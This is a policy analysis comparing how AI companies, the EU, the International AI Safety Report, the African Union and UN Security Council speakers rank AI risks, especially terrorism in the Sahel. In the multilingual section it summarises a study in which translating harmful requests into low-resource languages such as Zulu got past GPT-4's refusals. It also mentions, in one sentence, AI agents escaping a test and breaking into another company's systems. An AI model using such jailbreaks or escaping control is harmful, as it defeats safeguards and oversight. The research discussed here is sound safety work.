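The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

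The fourth brought OpenAI back to persuasion, which its first framework tracked and its second dropped. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would address persuasion through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. But in May 2026 it published a separate governance document for the EU code and California's law, and OpenAI (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the areas it covers. Governments can therefore change which dangers a company has to examine, at least if they control access to a market as large as Europe's.

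However, the Act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU's market. It is therefore unclear whether the Act would require a developer to plan for someone using its model to incite killings in Niger, if this had no effect in Europe.

The code describes manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A clone of an army chief's voice, sent to wavering officers during a coup, comes close to that description. Google's threshold is narrower. It covers a model that causes severe harm by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour as they interact with it. A chatbot that befriended and recruited young men could qualify, but a JNIM poster made with an image generator would not, because its audience never interacts with the model.

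Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, slightly more than it has on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But its chapter on misuse safeguards has separate tests for cyberattacks and for those weapons, and none under the heading of manipulation.

### What the International AI Safety Report covers

The *International AI Safety Report* also gives governments a scientific summary that no company wrote. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Bengio and the lead writers assemble the writing team. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the independent experts control the content.

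That arrangement keeps diplomats from influencing the science, but it leaves a government without a nominee no formal way to comment. The panel for the first full edition, in 2025, included nominees from Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, India and Brazil, but none from Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Somalia or Pakistan. Of the countries with the worst terrorism in 2026, Nigeria was therefore one of the few that could comment formally.

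The 2026 edition groups risks under three headings. Malicious use covers crime and fake content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own choices. The list is broader than the company frameworks because it includes fraud and unemployment.

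None of the report's risk chapters is about armed conflict or terrorism. Terrorists appear mainly as possible users of the AI capabilities it discusses, such as help with a biological weapon. The report is about general-purpose AI, so it also excludes many military systems, such as software that can only recognise a truck and steer a drone towards it.

In 2025, the report treated the global divide in AI research as a risk in its own right, alongside market concentration. The 2026 edition concentrated on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer gave the divide its own chapter. It still reports that adoption is uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The 2025 edition was closer to the concerns of governments whose main complaint about AI is lack of access.

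### Why drone attacks and propaganda fall below the thresholds

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how it chooses which dangers to plan for. It fully tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm in frontier AI, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that an attacker could not have caused it at that scale or cost without frontier AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

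JNIM's drone attacks most clearly fail the fourth criterion, because its pilots don't need frontier AI. The attacks also fail on severity if each is counted separately. OpenAI's definition does not explicitly require a single event, and a year's terrorism deaths worldwide would meet its threshold of "thousands". But most of the killers used guns, bombs and vehicles, so the total could not be attributed to AI.

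Propaganda fails the criteria for different reasons. Armed groups made effective videos long before they had AI. Nobody has measured how many deaths an AI-made video causes, and its effects usually build up slowly through recruitment. Governments can also arrest recruiters or broadcast replies, which makes the harm harder to call irremediable.

The money test makes attacks on poor countries less likely to qualify. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger together produce goods and services worth less than $100 billion a year. An attack could destroy a whole year's output in all three without reaching "hundreds of billions of dollars", whereas a cyberattack on a few large banks might reach it. The death criterion avoids this problem because it gives every death equal weight, whatever the victim's country.

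Google's lower level could cover smaller attacks. It applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. In August 2015, the Islamic State fired sulphur mustard at the Syrian town of Marea. An attack of about that size seems closer to the lower level than the upper one. Google has no equivalent lower level for manipulation or cyberattacks.

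Other company rules apply to harms that fall below the thresholds. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many of them, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Both companies' usage policies forbid support for terrorism and help with weapons. Staff look for violations, close accounts and publish selected cases. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI reported banning accounts in Rwanda that had written comments about the country's election to post on X.

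These usage policies can stop a propagandist whom the company catches. Under the frameworks, a company may delay a model because it could help someone make a pathogen, but it is much less likely to delay one because it writes fluent extremist sermons in Hausa. Usage policies also depend on the attacker having an account, so the developer cannot monitor or cut off a propagandist who runs an open-weight model on a laptop.

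### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country suffers 40 attacks a year that each kill 25 people, and also faces a 2 per cent chance each year of a single AI-assisted attack that kills 5,000. The frequent attacks rank higher by expected deaths per year (1,000 against 100), but the AI-assisted attack ranks higher by deaths in a single attack.

| | Frequent attacks | Rare catastrophe |
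|---|---|---|
| Deaths per event | 25 | 5,000 |
| Expected events per year | 40 | 0.02 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of deaths due to AI | 5% | 100% |
| Expected deaths per year due to AI | 50 | 100 |

A company and the country's defence minister can accept every number in the table and still prioritise different dangers. A company that ranks dangers by severity starts with the catastrophe, which would kill 200 times as many people per event. The minister starts with the frequent attacks because their expected death toll per year is ten times higher.

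The order changes again in the last two rows. If AI causes only one in twenty of the deaths in frequent attacks, even perfect AI safeguards would save 50 lives a year there, compared with 100 for the catastrophe. Safeguards against the frequent attacks would save more lives only if AI's share of those deaths were above 10 per cent. The minister and the company may therefore both be right, because insurgents can be the country's worst danger without being its worst danger from AI. Evidence from the Sahel suggests that AI's share is low, at least for now.

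The ranking also depends heavily on how many people a catastrophe could kill. An event that killed 10 million people would need only a one-in-10,000 chance each year to match the 1,000 expected deaths from the frequent attacks. A company that fears a pandemic can therefore rank it first by expected deaths too. But the one-in-10,000 chance is a guess, whereas the minister can count last year's deaths. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll falls to ten deaths a year.

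### Why companies put rare catastrophes first

Companies choose which dangers to plan for partly by scale. OpenAI sets a high threshold for the risks it plans for so that the worst ones get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for threats to humanity's existence or the basic stability of global systems, and no insurgency is likely to pose such a threat. Companies also worry about harm that people cannot undo. An army can retake a town, but nobody can recall a virus once it spreads, and people might not regain control of an AI system that had learned to resist them.

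Developers also argue that some protections depend on them. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it. Nobody in Bamako can do either job. Drones are different because JNIM could still order quadcopters if Anthropic closed, and governments could still use jammers, customs officers and soldiers against them.

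This last reason is the strongest because it does not depend on guessing the odds of a catastrophe. But it applies only to things that developers alone can do, and these go beyond the frameworks' main subjects. For example, only the developer of a closed model can decide whether it refuses to write a recruitment sermon in Fulfulde.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the sharp line between catastrophes and lesser harms. She argues that a catastrophe could also build up from smaller harms, such as manipulation and failing institutions, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. She has in mind damage such as fake recordings, mistrusted elections and frequent coups in one region. Her argument gives companies a reason to track such harms over time, but not a way to set a threshold. It would be hard to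 show that one model's release had made a state measurably weaker.

### Do safeguards work in African and South Asian languages?

A more practical complaint is that the safeguards may not work equally well in every language. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but they have done much of this training and testing in English. A model may therefore answer a dangerous request in another language that it would refuse in English.

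In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could be far more likely to comply with harmful requests in other languages than in English. They translated 520 harmful English requests with Google Translate, gave them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back. Fewer than 1 per cent of the requests succeeded in English, compared with about 13 per cent in Bengali and 53 per cent in Zulu. When an attacker could try each request in Zulu and three other languages with little online text, 79 per cent succeeded in at least one. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures illustrate the problem but may not reflect how today's models perform.

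In 2025, the international network of government AI safety institutes tested two more recent models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. AI graders, which companies use to check answers in bulk, also varied in reliability, so people who spoke the languages had to check the graders' judgements. A company that relies on such graders could miss failures in languages its staff do not speak.

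The ten languages did not include Hausa, Bambara, Fulfulde, Pashto or Urdu, all of which matter in the wars of the Sahel, Nigeria or Pakistan. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), which Yong wrote with other colleagues, reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that researchers also gave little attention to languages other than English, even widely spoken ones. Google's framework does not require tests in any particular language.

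Better safeguards in these languages would help against propaganda, though not against drones. They would also help against the dangers that companies already rank first. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that attackers cannot reliably get around a model's protections, and translation is one of the easiest ways to try. The people who used Zulu to get past GPT-4's refusals did not need to speak it, so an English speaker who wanted help with a pathogen could do the same.

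## What do African governments say about AI when they meet among themselves?

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states, fifteen of which sit on its Peace and Security Council. The Council normally decides by consensus, and after most meetings it publishes a communiqué listing its concerns, requests and decisions. No major power has a seat, so the communiqués are a good record of what African governments want when they aren't bargaining with the United States, China or the European Union.

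The record has gaps because Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, as suspended members, had no part in these decisions. Council members held informal talks with all three on 18 March 2025, two days before a meeting on AI, but these were about their political transitions. Outsiders also had some influence, since a UN technology official spoke at each of the Council's three main meetings on AI.

When they met among themselves, African governments discussed AI mostly as a technology that Africa should own, finance and help to regulate. They dealt with terrorism at separate meetings, where they treated AI as a tool for the state.

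### Three communiqués on AI

The African Union (AU) Peace and Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 13 June 2024, with Uganda in the chair. *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214* (2024), which came out of the meeting, is largely a list of tasks for the AU Commission, the union's permanent staff. The Council asked for a study of AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development, an advisory group of experts, and rules for armies that use AI. It wanted AI to be used for mediation, early warning of conflict and countering false information. It also called for equal access to AI for developing countries and a global compact on the technology. The communiqué does not mention terrorism or coups.

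Ministers on the African Union Peace and Security Council discussed AI on 20 March 2025, under Morocco's chairmanship, and focused more on the threats their governments face at home. According to the *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025) from Amani Africa, a think tank in Addis Ababa that follows the Council, they wanted to raise awareness of the risk that non-state actors would misuse AI, particularly military AI. They also asked for early-warning systems that use AI to detect radicalisation, violence between communities and emerging conflicts.

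Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the AU Commission, had been blunter in his speech to the ministers. He told them that terrorist groups were already using AI for malicious purposes, and he recommended that governments strengthen their own AI for counter-terrorism (Youssouf, 2025, *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*). He devoted more of the speech to how AI could help fight terrorists, such as by tracking their movements and spotting suspicious payments, than to how terrorists were using it.

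Most of the other decisions from March 2025 concerned new institutions. The Council proposed an African charter on AI, a centre to monitor AI developments, a fund, a centre of excellence, a training academy and a yearly gathering of national AI centres. Amani Africa complained that the Council had lost track of its earlier orders. The new communiqué omitted the study, the rules for military AI and the half-yearly reports that members had requested nine months before.

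The third text, the AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339*, came from a ministerial meeting that Ethiopia chaired on 16 April 2026. Its dominant theme is AI sovereignty, meaning a state's or region's control over the data, computing power and AI systems it depends on. The ministers wanted Africa to "shape and control its AI technology". They backed policies that would keep data on the continent, transfer technology to African countries and make suppliers disclose their source code. (Source code alone is not enough to run a frontier model, which also needs the trained parameters.) They also asked for a stronger African voice in setting global rules and told the Commission to speed up work on the fund, which would pay for infrastructure and startups.

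In a paragraph on misuse, the ministers list cybercrime, disinformation, breaches of privacy, violence aided by technology, and the possible use of AI as a weapon, especially in conflicts. Their remedy is to close the gaps in electricity, computing power, data and expertise within Africa and between Africa and the rest of the world. More expertise would help a government recognise a faked recording of its army chief. But the ministers do not match any of these resources to a particular danger, and a country would need most of them to build an AI industry anyway.

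The ministers did not mention terrorism, coups or loss of control. They did endorse "meaningful human control", but that phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In that debate it means that people should make the decisions about using force, and it does not cover an AI system that resists correction.

Gedion Timothewos, the Ethiopian foreign minister who chaired the meeting, spoke of possible misuse of AI by terrorist and criminal networks, according to *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026) from the state news agency ENA. His Moroccan counterpart focused on manipulated information and hate speech, according to APA News' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*. The published communiqué does not show whether someone removed a phrase about terrorists or nobody proposed one.

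### The counter-terrorism text of July 2026

Three months later, the AU Peace and Security Council met at ministerial level on terrorism, with Uganda again in the chair. Its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1354* (2026) reads very differently from the outcome of the earlier meeting.

| | Meeting on AI, April 2026 | Meeting on terrorism, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aims | AI sovereignty, infrastructure, funding, a voice in global rules | Cutting off terrorists' money and recruits, sharing intelligence, stronger security forces |
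| Dangers from technology | Cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations, technology-facilitated violence, weaponization | Drones, home-made bombs, digital technologies used for propaganda, recruitment and planning |
| Uses of AI by governments | Preventing conflict, mediation, peace operations, reconstruction | Prediction, early warning, detecting extremist content |
| Terrorism | Not mentioned | The subject of the text |
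| Coups | Not mentioned | Only in the title of a 2022 summit |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New rules requested | Adaptable rules or a charter for AI | A framework on terrorists' use of new technology; guidelines on AI against terrorism |

At a meeting on terrorism, the Council asked the Commission for a continental framework on terrorists' use of emerging technologies. The framework is to build on the Algeria Guiding Principles, a set of non-binding UN recommendations. The Council gave drones, encrypted platforms and digital finance as examples of these technologies, but not AI. The communiqué mentions AI only in a request for guidelines, which refers to use by governments rather than terrorists.

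That may be a sound judgement, because the evidence on drones is much stronger than the evidence on AI. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, found limited data on African groups' use of AI. Its example was the Islamic State's West African branch, which had used AI to edit videos and written messages. A minister with a small budget for new equipment would be right to buy drone jammers before deepfake detectors.

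The April and July requests both include changes to the Continental Early Warning System, which collects information on brewing conflicts and alerts the Council. In April members asked for AI tools to help it collect data, map risks and make forecasts. In July they asked for it to include indicators of radicalisation. A workshop in Kigali in November 2025 had already adopted a joint plan with Africa's regional organisations for using AI in early warning, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Software that looks for signs of extremism can also be used against peaceful opponents, though the July text requires counter-terrorism measures to comply with human rights law.

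### Why are the two subjects separate?

Different drafters probably do not explain the difference between the two texts, since drafting communiqués is formally part of the mandate of the Council's Committee of Experts, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report 180*. A change of chair does not explain it either, because Uganda presided both in June 2024, when the Council discussed AI without mentioning terrorism, and in July 2026.

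In December 2025, the AU's counter-terrorism, police and intelligence bodies briefed the AU Peace and Security Council at a meeting on early warning. The resulting *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1320* (2025) covers terrorism, coups, online recruitment and the mobile-money networks of extremist groups, but not AI. In April 2026, the Council heard instead from the head of Ethiopia's AI institute, the chair of the AU's advisory group on AI and the UN technology official. Each group of specialists seems to have discussed its own subject and left out the other group's.

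When military leaders run the meeting, they do discuss AI and extremism together. PRNigeria's *Africa's Defence Chiefs Champion AI, Youth Empowerment in War on Extremism* reports that military leaders at a summit in Abuja called AI one of the central weapons in their fight against extremism. But they too were talking about AI used by their own forces.

A second possibility is that African governments see AI primarily as a development issue. The AU's 2024 Continental AI Strategy suggests this. In the April 2026 communiqué, the Council summarised the strategy's emphasis as using AI for development, building capabilities, minimising risks, attracting investment and cooperating, and only one of those five is about danger. In May 2025, a conference in Addis Ababa declared AI a strategic priority and called for investment, inclusion and innovation, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares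 AI a Strategic Priority* (2025). Africa has about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Amani Africa. To a government in that position, dependence on foreign suppliers is a more immediate problem than a foreign laboratory's frontier model deceiving its developers.

This would explain why a body set up to deal with wars asks for money for startups. It explains less well why the body doesn't mention terrorists, because the AU's development planners did think about security. In the framework for the strategy, they warned that AI could worsen conflicts through wrong predictions or autonomous weapons (Amani Africa, *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance*, 2025), and they called for an expert group on the subject.

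The third possible explanation, and the most convincing one for the absence of terrorism from the discussion of AI, is that terrorism already has its own institutions. The AU has a counter-terrorism convention inherited from its predecessor, a Counter-Terrorism Centre, a Council subcommittee that recently began work, and a political champion in Algeria's president, Abdelmadjid Tebboune. In July 2026 the Council added a plan of action for 2026 to 2030. AI has a separate champion, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, along with the advisory group and the promised fund. A minister worried about drones can therefore raise them in the counter-terrorism bodies and doesn't need the meeting on AI. allAfrica (2026) reported that when the Council met its European Union counterpart in November 2026, counter-terrorism and AI governance were separate items on a list of four.

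The timing of the meetings fits this explanation. The Council spent the day before its March 2025 meeting on AI discussing deradicalisation. Members called for research on how technology affects extremism and for closer work with technology companies to remove extremist content. The outcome on AI did include non-state actors and radicalisation that time. In April 2026, the next item on the Council's programme was a visit to the Ethiopian AI Institute. Two meetings are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that what governments say about AI depends partly on what else they are doing that week.

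This makes the April text hard to interpret as evidence about internal threats. Ethiopia's army has been fighting insurgents in the Amhara and Oromia regions, yet its foreign minister chaired a meeting that put sovereignty and infrastructure first. That seems to count against the idea that governments under attack raise the threat of insurgents in every discussion of AI. But if the AU handles terrorism elsewhere, its omission from a text on AI is weak evidence of how much ministers fear it. It is safer to conclude that they don't regard terrorism as mainly an AI problem.

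The demand for sovereignty also extends beyond AI. In August 2026 the AU Peace and Security Council discussed a tool for mapping threats across the continent, which the AU's own agencies would run. According to its *Communiqué of the 1364th Meeting of the PSC* (2026), members asked the Commission to keep consulting them "to dispel any perceptions of external oversight". Governments uneasy about scrutiny from their own union would probably resist foreign inspection of their AI systems whether or not they faced an insurgency. This supports Acharya's argument that weaker states make rules to protect their autonomy.

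### From optimism to realism?

In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Solomon Ayele Dersso, Amani Africa's founding director, and his colleague Previne Habu (2026) argue that the Council had become less optimistic about AI by its April 2026 meeting. In 2024 it expected the technology to promote peace, democracy and development. By 2026 it was asking who would control AI and on whose terms Africa would use it.

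Some of the early enthusiasm rested on weak numbers. Dersso and Habu themselves repeat a projection that AI will contribute $2.9 trillion to $4.8 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. The continent now produces roughly $3 trillion a year, so the projection is hard to believe unless it is a total over many years.

Their reading is right about ownership, since ministers did become more realistic about their dependence on foreign companies, but it is less accurate about violence. The 2024 communiqué already included requests for rules on military AI and for work on the laws of war, which is hardly naive. The supposedly more realistic 2026 text also omits the 2025 warning about non-state actors.

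Dersso and Habu also list issues the Council still neglects. These include autonomous weapons, AI-driven drone warfare and algorithms that choose targets, since drones have become a preferred weapon in several African conflicts. The list also covers the electricity and water that data centres consume, on a continent where nearly half the people have no electricity, and the jobs that automation could take from a young workforce. Dersso and Habu want firmer protection of human rights against facial recognition and other tools of digital authoritarianism. They are also concerned that several AU bodies are writing AI policies that may be inconsistent.

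Amani Africa's list includes neither terrorists' use of AI nor loss of control over AI. The organization is independent of the governments it follows, so diplomatic caution cannot explain these omissions. In its briefing for the March 2025 meeting, it had cited the Islamic State's armed drones as a reason for better regulation and technical capacity.

### The Common African Position on AI

The AU is supposed to counter fragmentation by adopting a Common African Position, an agreed statement that African diplomats can defend in negotiations with the rest of the world. The AU's founding treaty lists promoting such positions among its aims. The best-known example is the 2005 Ezulwini Consensus on UN Security Council reform, which the Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report 185* describes as a unified African stance. That unity has not yet won Africa a permanent seat on the Council.

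The Council ordered a common position on AI in June 2024 and wanted it in time for a UN summit that September. It repeated the request in March 2025. In April 2026 it asked the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of both the position and the study of AI's effects. The common position does not appear to have been adopted by early December 2026. The April 2026 text does not mention the separate position on the laws of war, which the Council assigned to a legal expert in 2024.

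In January 2024 the AU's Council adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, which shows that the AU can finish such documents. A common position on AI is harder because the subject ranges from weapons to school curricula and because members' AI industries are at very different stages. Those in East and southern Africa are comparatively mature, while central Africa has barely begun.

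Much of the work falls to the advisory group, which first met on 6 March 2025. It has nine members, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*, and its chair, Samson Itodo, runs Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civic organisation. The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* lists the group's tasks, which include peacebuilding, democratic processes, cybersecurity, early warning, misinformation and the ethics of military AI, but not counter-terrorism. The group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to plan the common position, and by April 2026 it had made progress on a shorter policy brief.

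Advocates for women's security have had more success than counter-terrorism officials in getting a specific concern into this process. On 9 March 2026 the AU Peace and Security Council met on women, AI and technology-facilitated violence. In its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1334* (2026), members asked for a system to track the risks to women from AI use "by both state and non-state actors". They urged governments to include deepfakes and online abuse in their national plans on women, peace and security. The AU was still making this call in November, according to Whitehead's *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* (2026). Members also instructed the advisory group to cover women's concerns in the common position. The July communiqué on terrorism contains no comparable instruction to address armed groups.

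## What have governments told the Security Council about AI?

Several African governments have said much the same thing about AI in the UN Security Council, in front of the United States, China and Russia, as they say among themselves at the African Union. In September 2025 the president of Somalia, whose army is fighting al-Shabaab, warned the Council of "digital colonialism" and did not mention terrorism. The foreign ministers of Guyana and Panama, neither of which faces an insurgency, said more about extremists and other armed groups. A year later the Council held its first meeting on the safety of the most capable AI systems, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers.

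### Who put AI on the Council's agenda?

The United Kingdom called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held an open debate, in which governments outside the Council may also speak, in September 2025. France held a briefing on frontier AI in September 2026. Each government used its month in the Council's presidency to hold its meeting.

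The early meetings had little to do with armed groups. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres said AI could be a "defining moment" for hate speech and disinformation, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. That December, Albania and the United Arab Emirates chose the same topics for an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that any member can host. Greece, France and South Korea organised another informal meeting on AI in April 2025.

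None of these hosts was fighting an insurgency at home. Governments facing internal threats attended the meetings, but other governments called them and chose the subject. This is modest evidence against the idea that the fears of threatened governments drive the agenda. The evidence is limited because an elected member holds the month-long presidency only once or twice in a two-year term, and a country with a war on its own soil has other subjects to raise.

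Council members have found it harder to agree on what the Council should do. On 31 December 2025, as its Council term ended, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security. Only France, Denmark and Greece supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. No African, Asian or Latin American member joined them. The Council continued its discussions with an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* notes.

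### Which risks did speakers name in September 2025?

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the open debate on 24 September 2025. So many governments wanted to speak that it ran into a third day. South Korea had asked them to discuss the benefits and risks of AI, the role of the Council, and their own approach to using AI responsibly, including in their armed forces.

After an opening speech by Guterres, two scientists briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years, and that nobody yet knew how to design systems that would always follow instructions. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, called for smaller models that poorer countries could afford to build, and for systems that work properly in languages other than English.

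The table shows which risks Bengio and ten governments named, based on the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). "Partly" means the speaker mentioned a risk only in general or indirect terms.

| Speaker | Armed groups | Autonomous weapons | Disinformation | Dependency or inequality | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control |
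|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Algeria | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sierra Leone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Guyana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Panama | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Pakistan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United States | No | No | No | No | No | Dismissed |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
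| Russia | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bengio (briefer) | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Among these speakers, only Bengio explained how AI might escape human control. China, Russia and Panama said in general terms that people must stay in charge of it. Russia's delegate added that a race to develop an uncontrolled technology could threaten humanity's future, a stronger warning than the British or American speakers gave. Lee, who is not in the table, warned of more familiar dangers, saying that if AI escaped human control, the result would be rampant disinformation and a surge in terrorism and cyberattacks.

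Bengio also warned that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop, a danger that the leading AI companies all rank among the worst. Of the ten governments, only the United Kingdom clearly raised it. Guyana's minister referred more loosely to weapons of mass destruction. The American speaker named none of the six risks. The table therefore does not show a split between a Global South worried about terrorists and major powers worried about runaway AI.

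Bengio and the African governments did agree on one point, though for different reasons. The first risk Bengio listed was that AI could concentrate economic, political and military power in a few companies or countries. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Musa Kabba, asked for a global framework to limit that concentration. Bengio feared what someone might do with such power, while Kabba was thinking of the harm that earlier inventions, including slave ships and gunpowder, had done to Africans.

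### Governments fighting armed groups

Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, proposed three priorities. The first was global standards, including Council guidelines on AI in peacekeeping and security operations. He then asked for fair access to AI and an end to technological dependency, and complained that outsiders too often control both the technology and the data of the communities it affects. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that he spoke in that context of "digital colonialism, particularly in Africa".

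His third priority was the danger to peace and security, including from autonomous weapons, disinformation and interference in fragile peace processes. He wanted regular assessments of new AI threats, early-warning systems, and ways to hold those who misuse AI to account. Those people could include Al-Shabaab, but he did not mention the group or terrorists in general. This omission is more significant than usual because terrorists would naturally come up in this part of the speech.

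Pakistan ranks first in the world for the impact of terrorism, but its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, spoke to the Council about the fighting with India in May 2025 and did not mention the Pakistani Taliban or Baloch separatists. He said the conflict was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) against another. Asif argued that AI makes war easier to start and leaves leaders less time to stop it. He wanted a ban on military AI without meaningful human control, and talks on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

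The speech by Yemen's vice-president, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, fits the hypothesis best. Yemen has no seat on the Council, but he used the open debate to accuse the Houthis, who hold the capital and much of the north, of using AI for propaganda and disinformation. He wanted AI to help track their movements and find smuggled weapons. He also presented this domestic enemy as an international threat by linking the Houthis to attacks on shipping, energy supplies and the world economy.

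A government could talk about its own armed opponents in this debate, as Al-Zubaidi did, but the leaders of Somalia and Pakistan chose other subjects. Somalia's speech is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because its president put access and independence ahead of a war in his own country. Pakistan faces both insurgents and India, and its minister talked about India. He may have done so because the Council is a good place to complain about India, or because he thinks AI matters more in a war between states than against insurgents. The second view would be reasonable, given the available evidence about insurgents' drones.

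### Governments at peace

The African members and Guyana often make joint statements to the Council. In this debate they spoke separately, so the differences between their statements are more informative than usual.

Algeria comes closest to the expected pattern. It fought Islamist insurgents in the 1990s, shares long borders with Mali and Niger, and leads the African Union's work on counter-terrorism. Its foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, asked for rules to keep new weapons from non-state armed groups. Fourteen months earlier, the Azawad Liberation Front had made its first attacks with one-way drones at Tinzaouaten, on Algeria's border. But the request takes up one clause of his speech. He spent much longer on data sovereignty and Africa's lack of computing power, and said the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for other people's military technology.

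Kabba spoke for Sierra Leone, whose civil war ended in 2002. He also mentioned the diversion of AI to non-state actors in a single clause, and otherwise defended the African Union's strategy. He was the only speaker in the table to request a worldwide survey of how armies and other forces actually use AI, because there is so little data. Such a survey would help governments that want to know whether insurgents use AI or merely drones.

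The more detailed warnings came from the Americas. Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Todd, said that autonomous weapons were cheap, accessible and easy to produce, which made it easier for non-state actors to use them. His description fits ordinary drones, but published accounts of insurgent attacks in Africa describe drones with human pilots. He also warned that people were using AI to evade UN sanctions, and suggested that the Council use AI to catch them.

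Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, said extremist groups were using AI to radicalise and recruit people and to raise money, and that they looked for vulnerable people on video games and other platforms. He wanted an international legal framework and independent audits of AI systems. He said companies that build large models could not go on escaping public scrutiny. Panama has never had to fight JNIM or al-Shabaab, but it made one of the strongest cases in the debate for controls on AI companies.

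United Nations transcripts of the later sessions show that the delegate from Nepal, which was not on the Council, worried about reliance on foreign platforms, shortages of skills and equipment, and poorer countries having no say. Nepal's civil war ended in 2006, yet its complaint is close to Somalia's. This suggests that poverty and dependence explain the request better than war does. Nepal's delegate went further than Somalia's president on armed groups, asking for a framework to hold non-state actors to account for malicious use of AI.

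Brazil and Malaysia spoke about a foreign war, condemning the reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Thailand, which had fought Cambodia two months earlier, worried about cyberattacks on essential services and cross-border disinformation. El Salvador's delegate talked about bad data, technical breakdowns and erratic behaviour in military systems, which are closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than most of what the larger countries raised.

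### The major powers disagree about who should make the rules

The American speaker was Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said of global AI governance. He described concern about social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. Nine months earlier, under President Biden, the United States had made a meeting on AI the main event of its Council presidency. The American position shifted with the change of president, although the dangers facing the country had not changed much.

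Kratsios did offer something to governments that want access. The United States planned to export complete packages of AI technology so that allies and trade partners could build "sovereign" systems with American components. A Somali minister might welcome the equipment but still question how sovereign a system supplied entirely by another country would be.

China's vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, competed for the same audience by promising developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. He attacked countries that restrict access to their technology, a complaint China often makes about American limits on chip exports. He wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance. China was the only permanent member to ask the Council directly to deal with the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks, and its request went further on terrorism than anything in the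 Somali or Pakistani speech.

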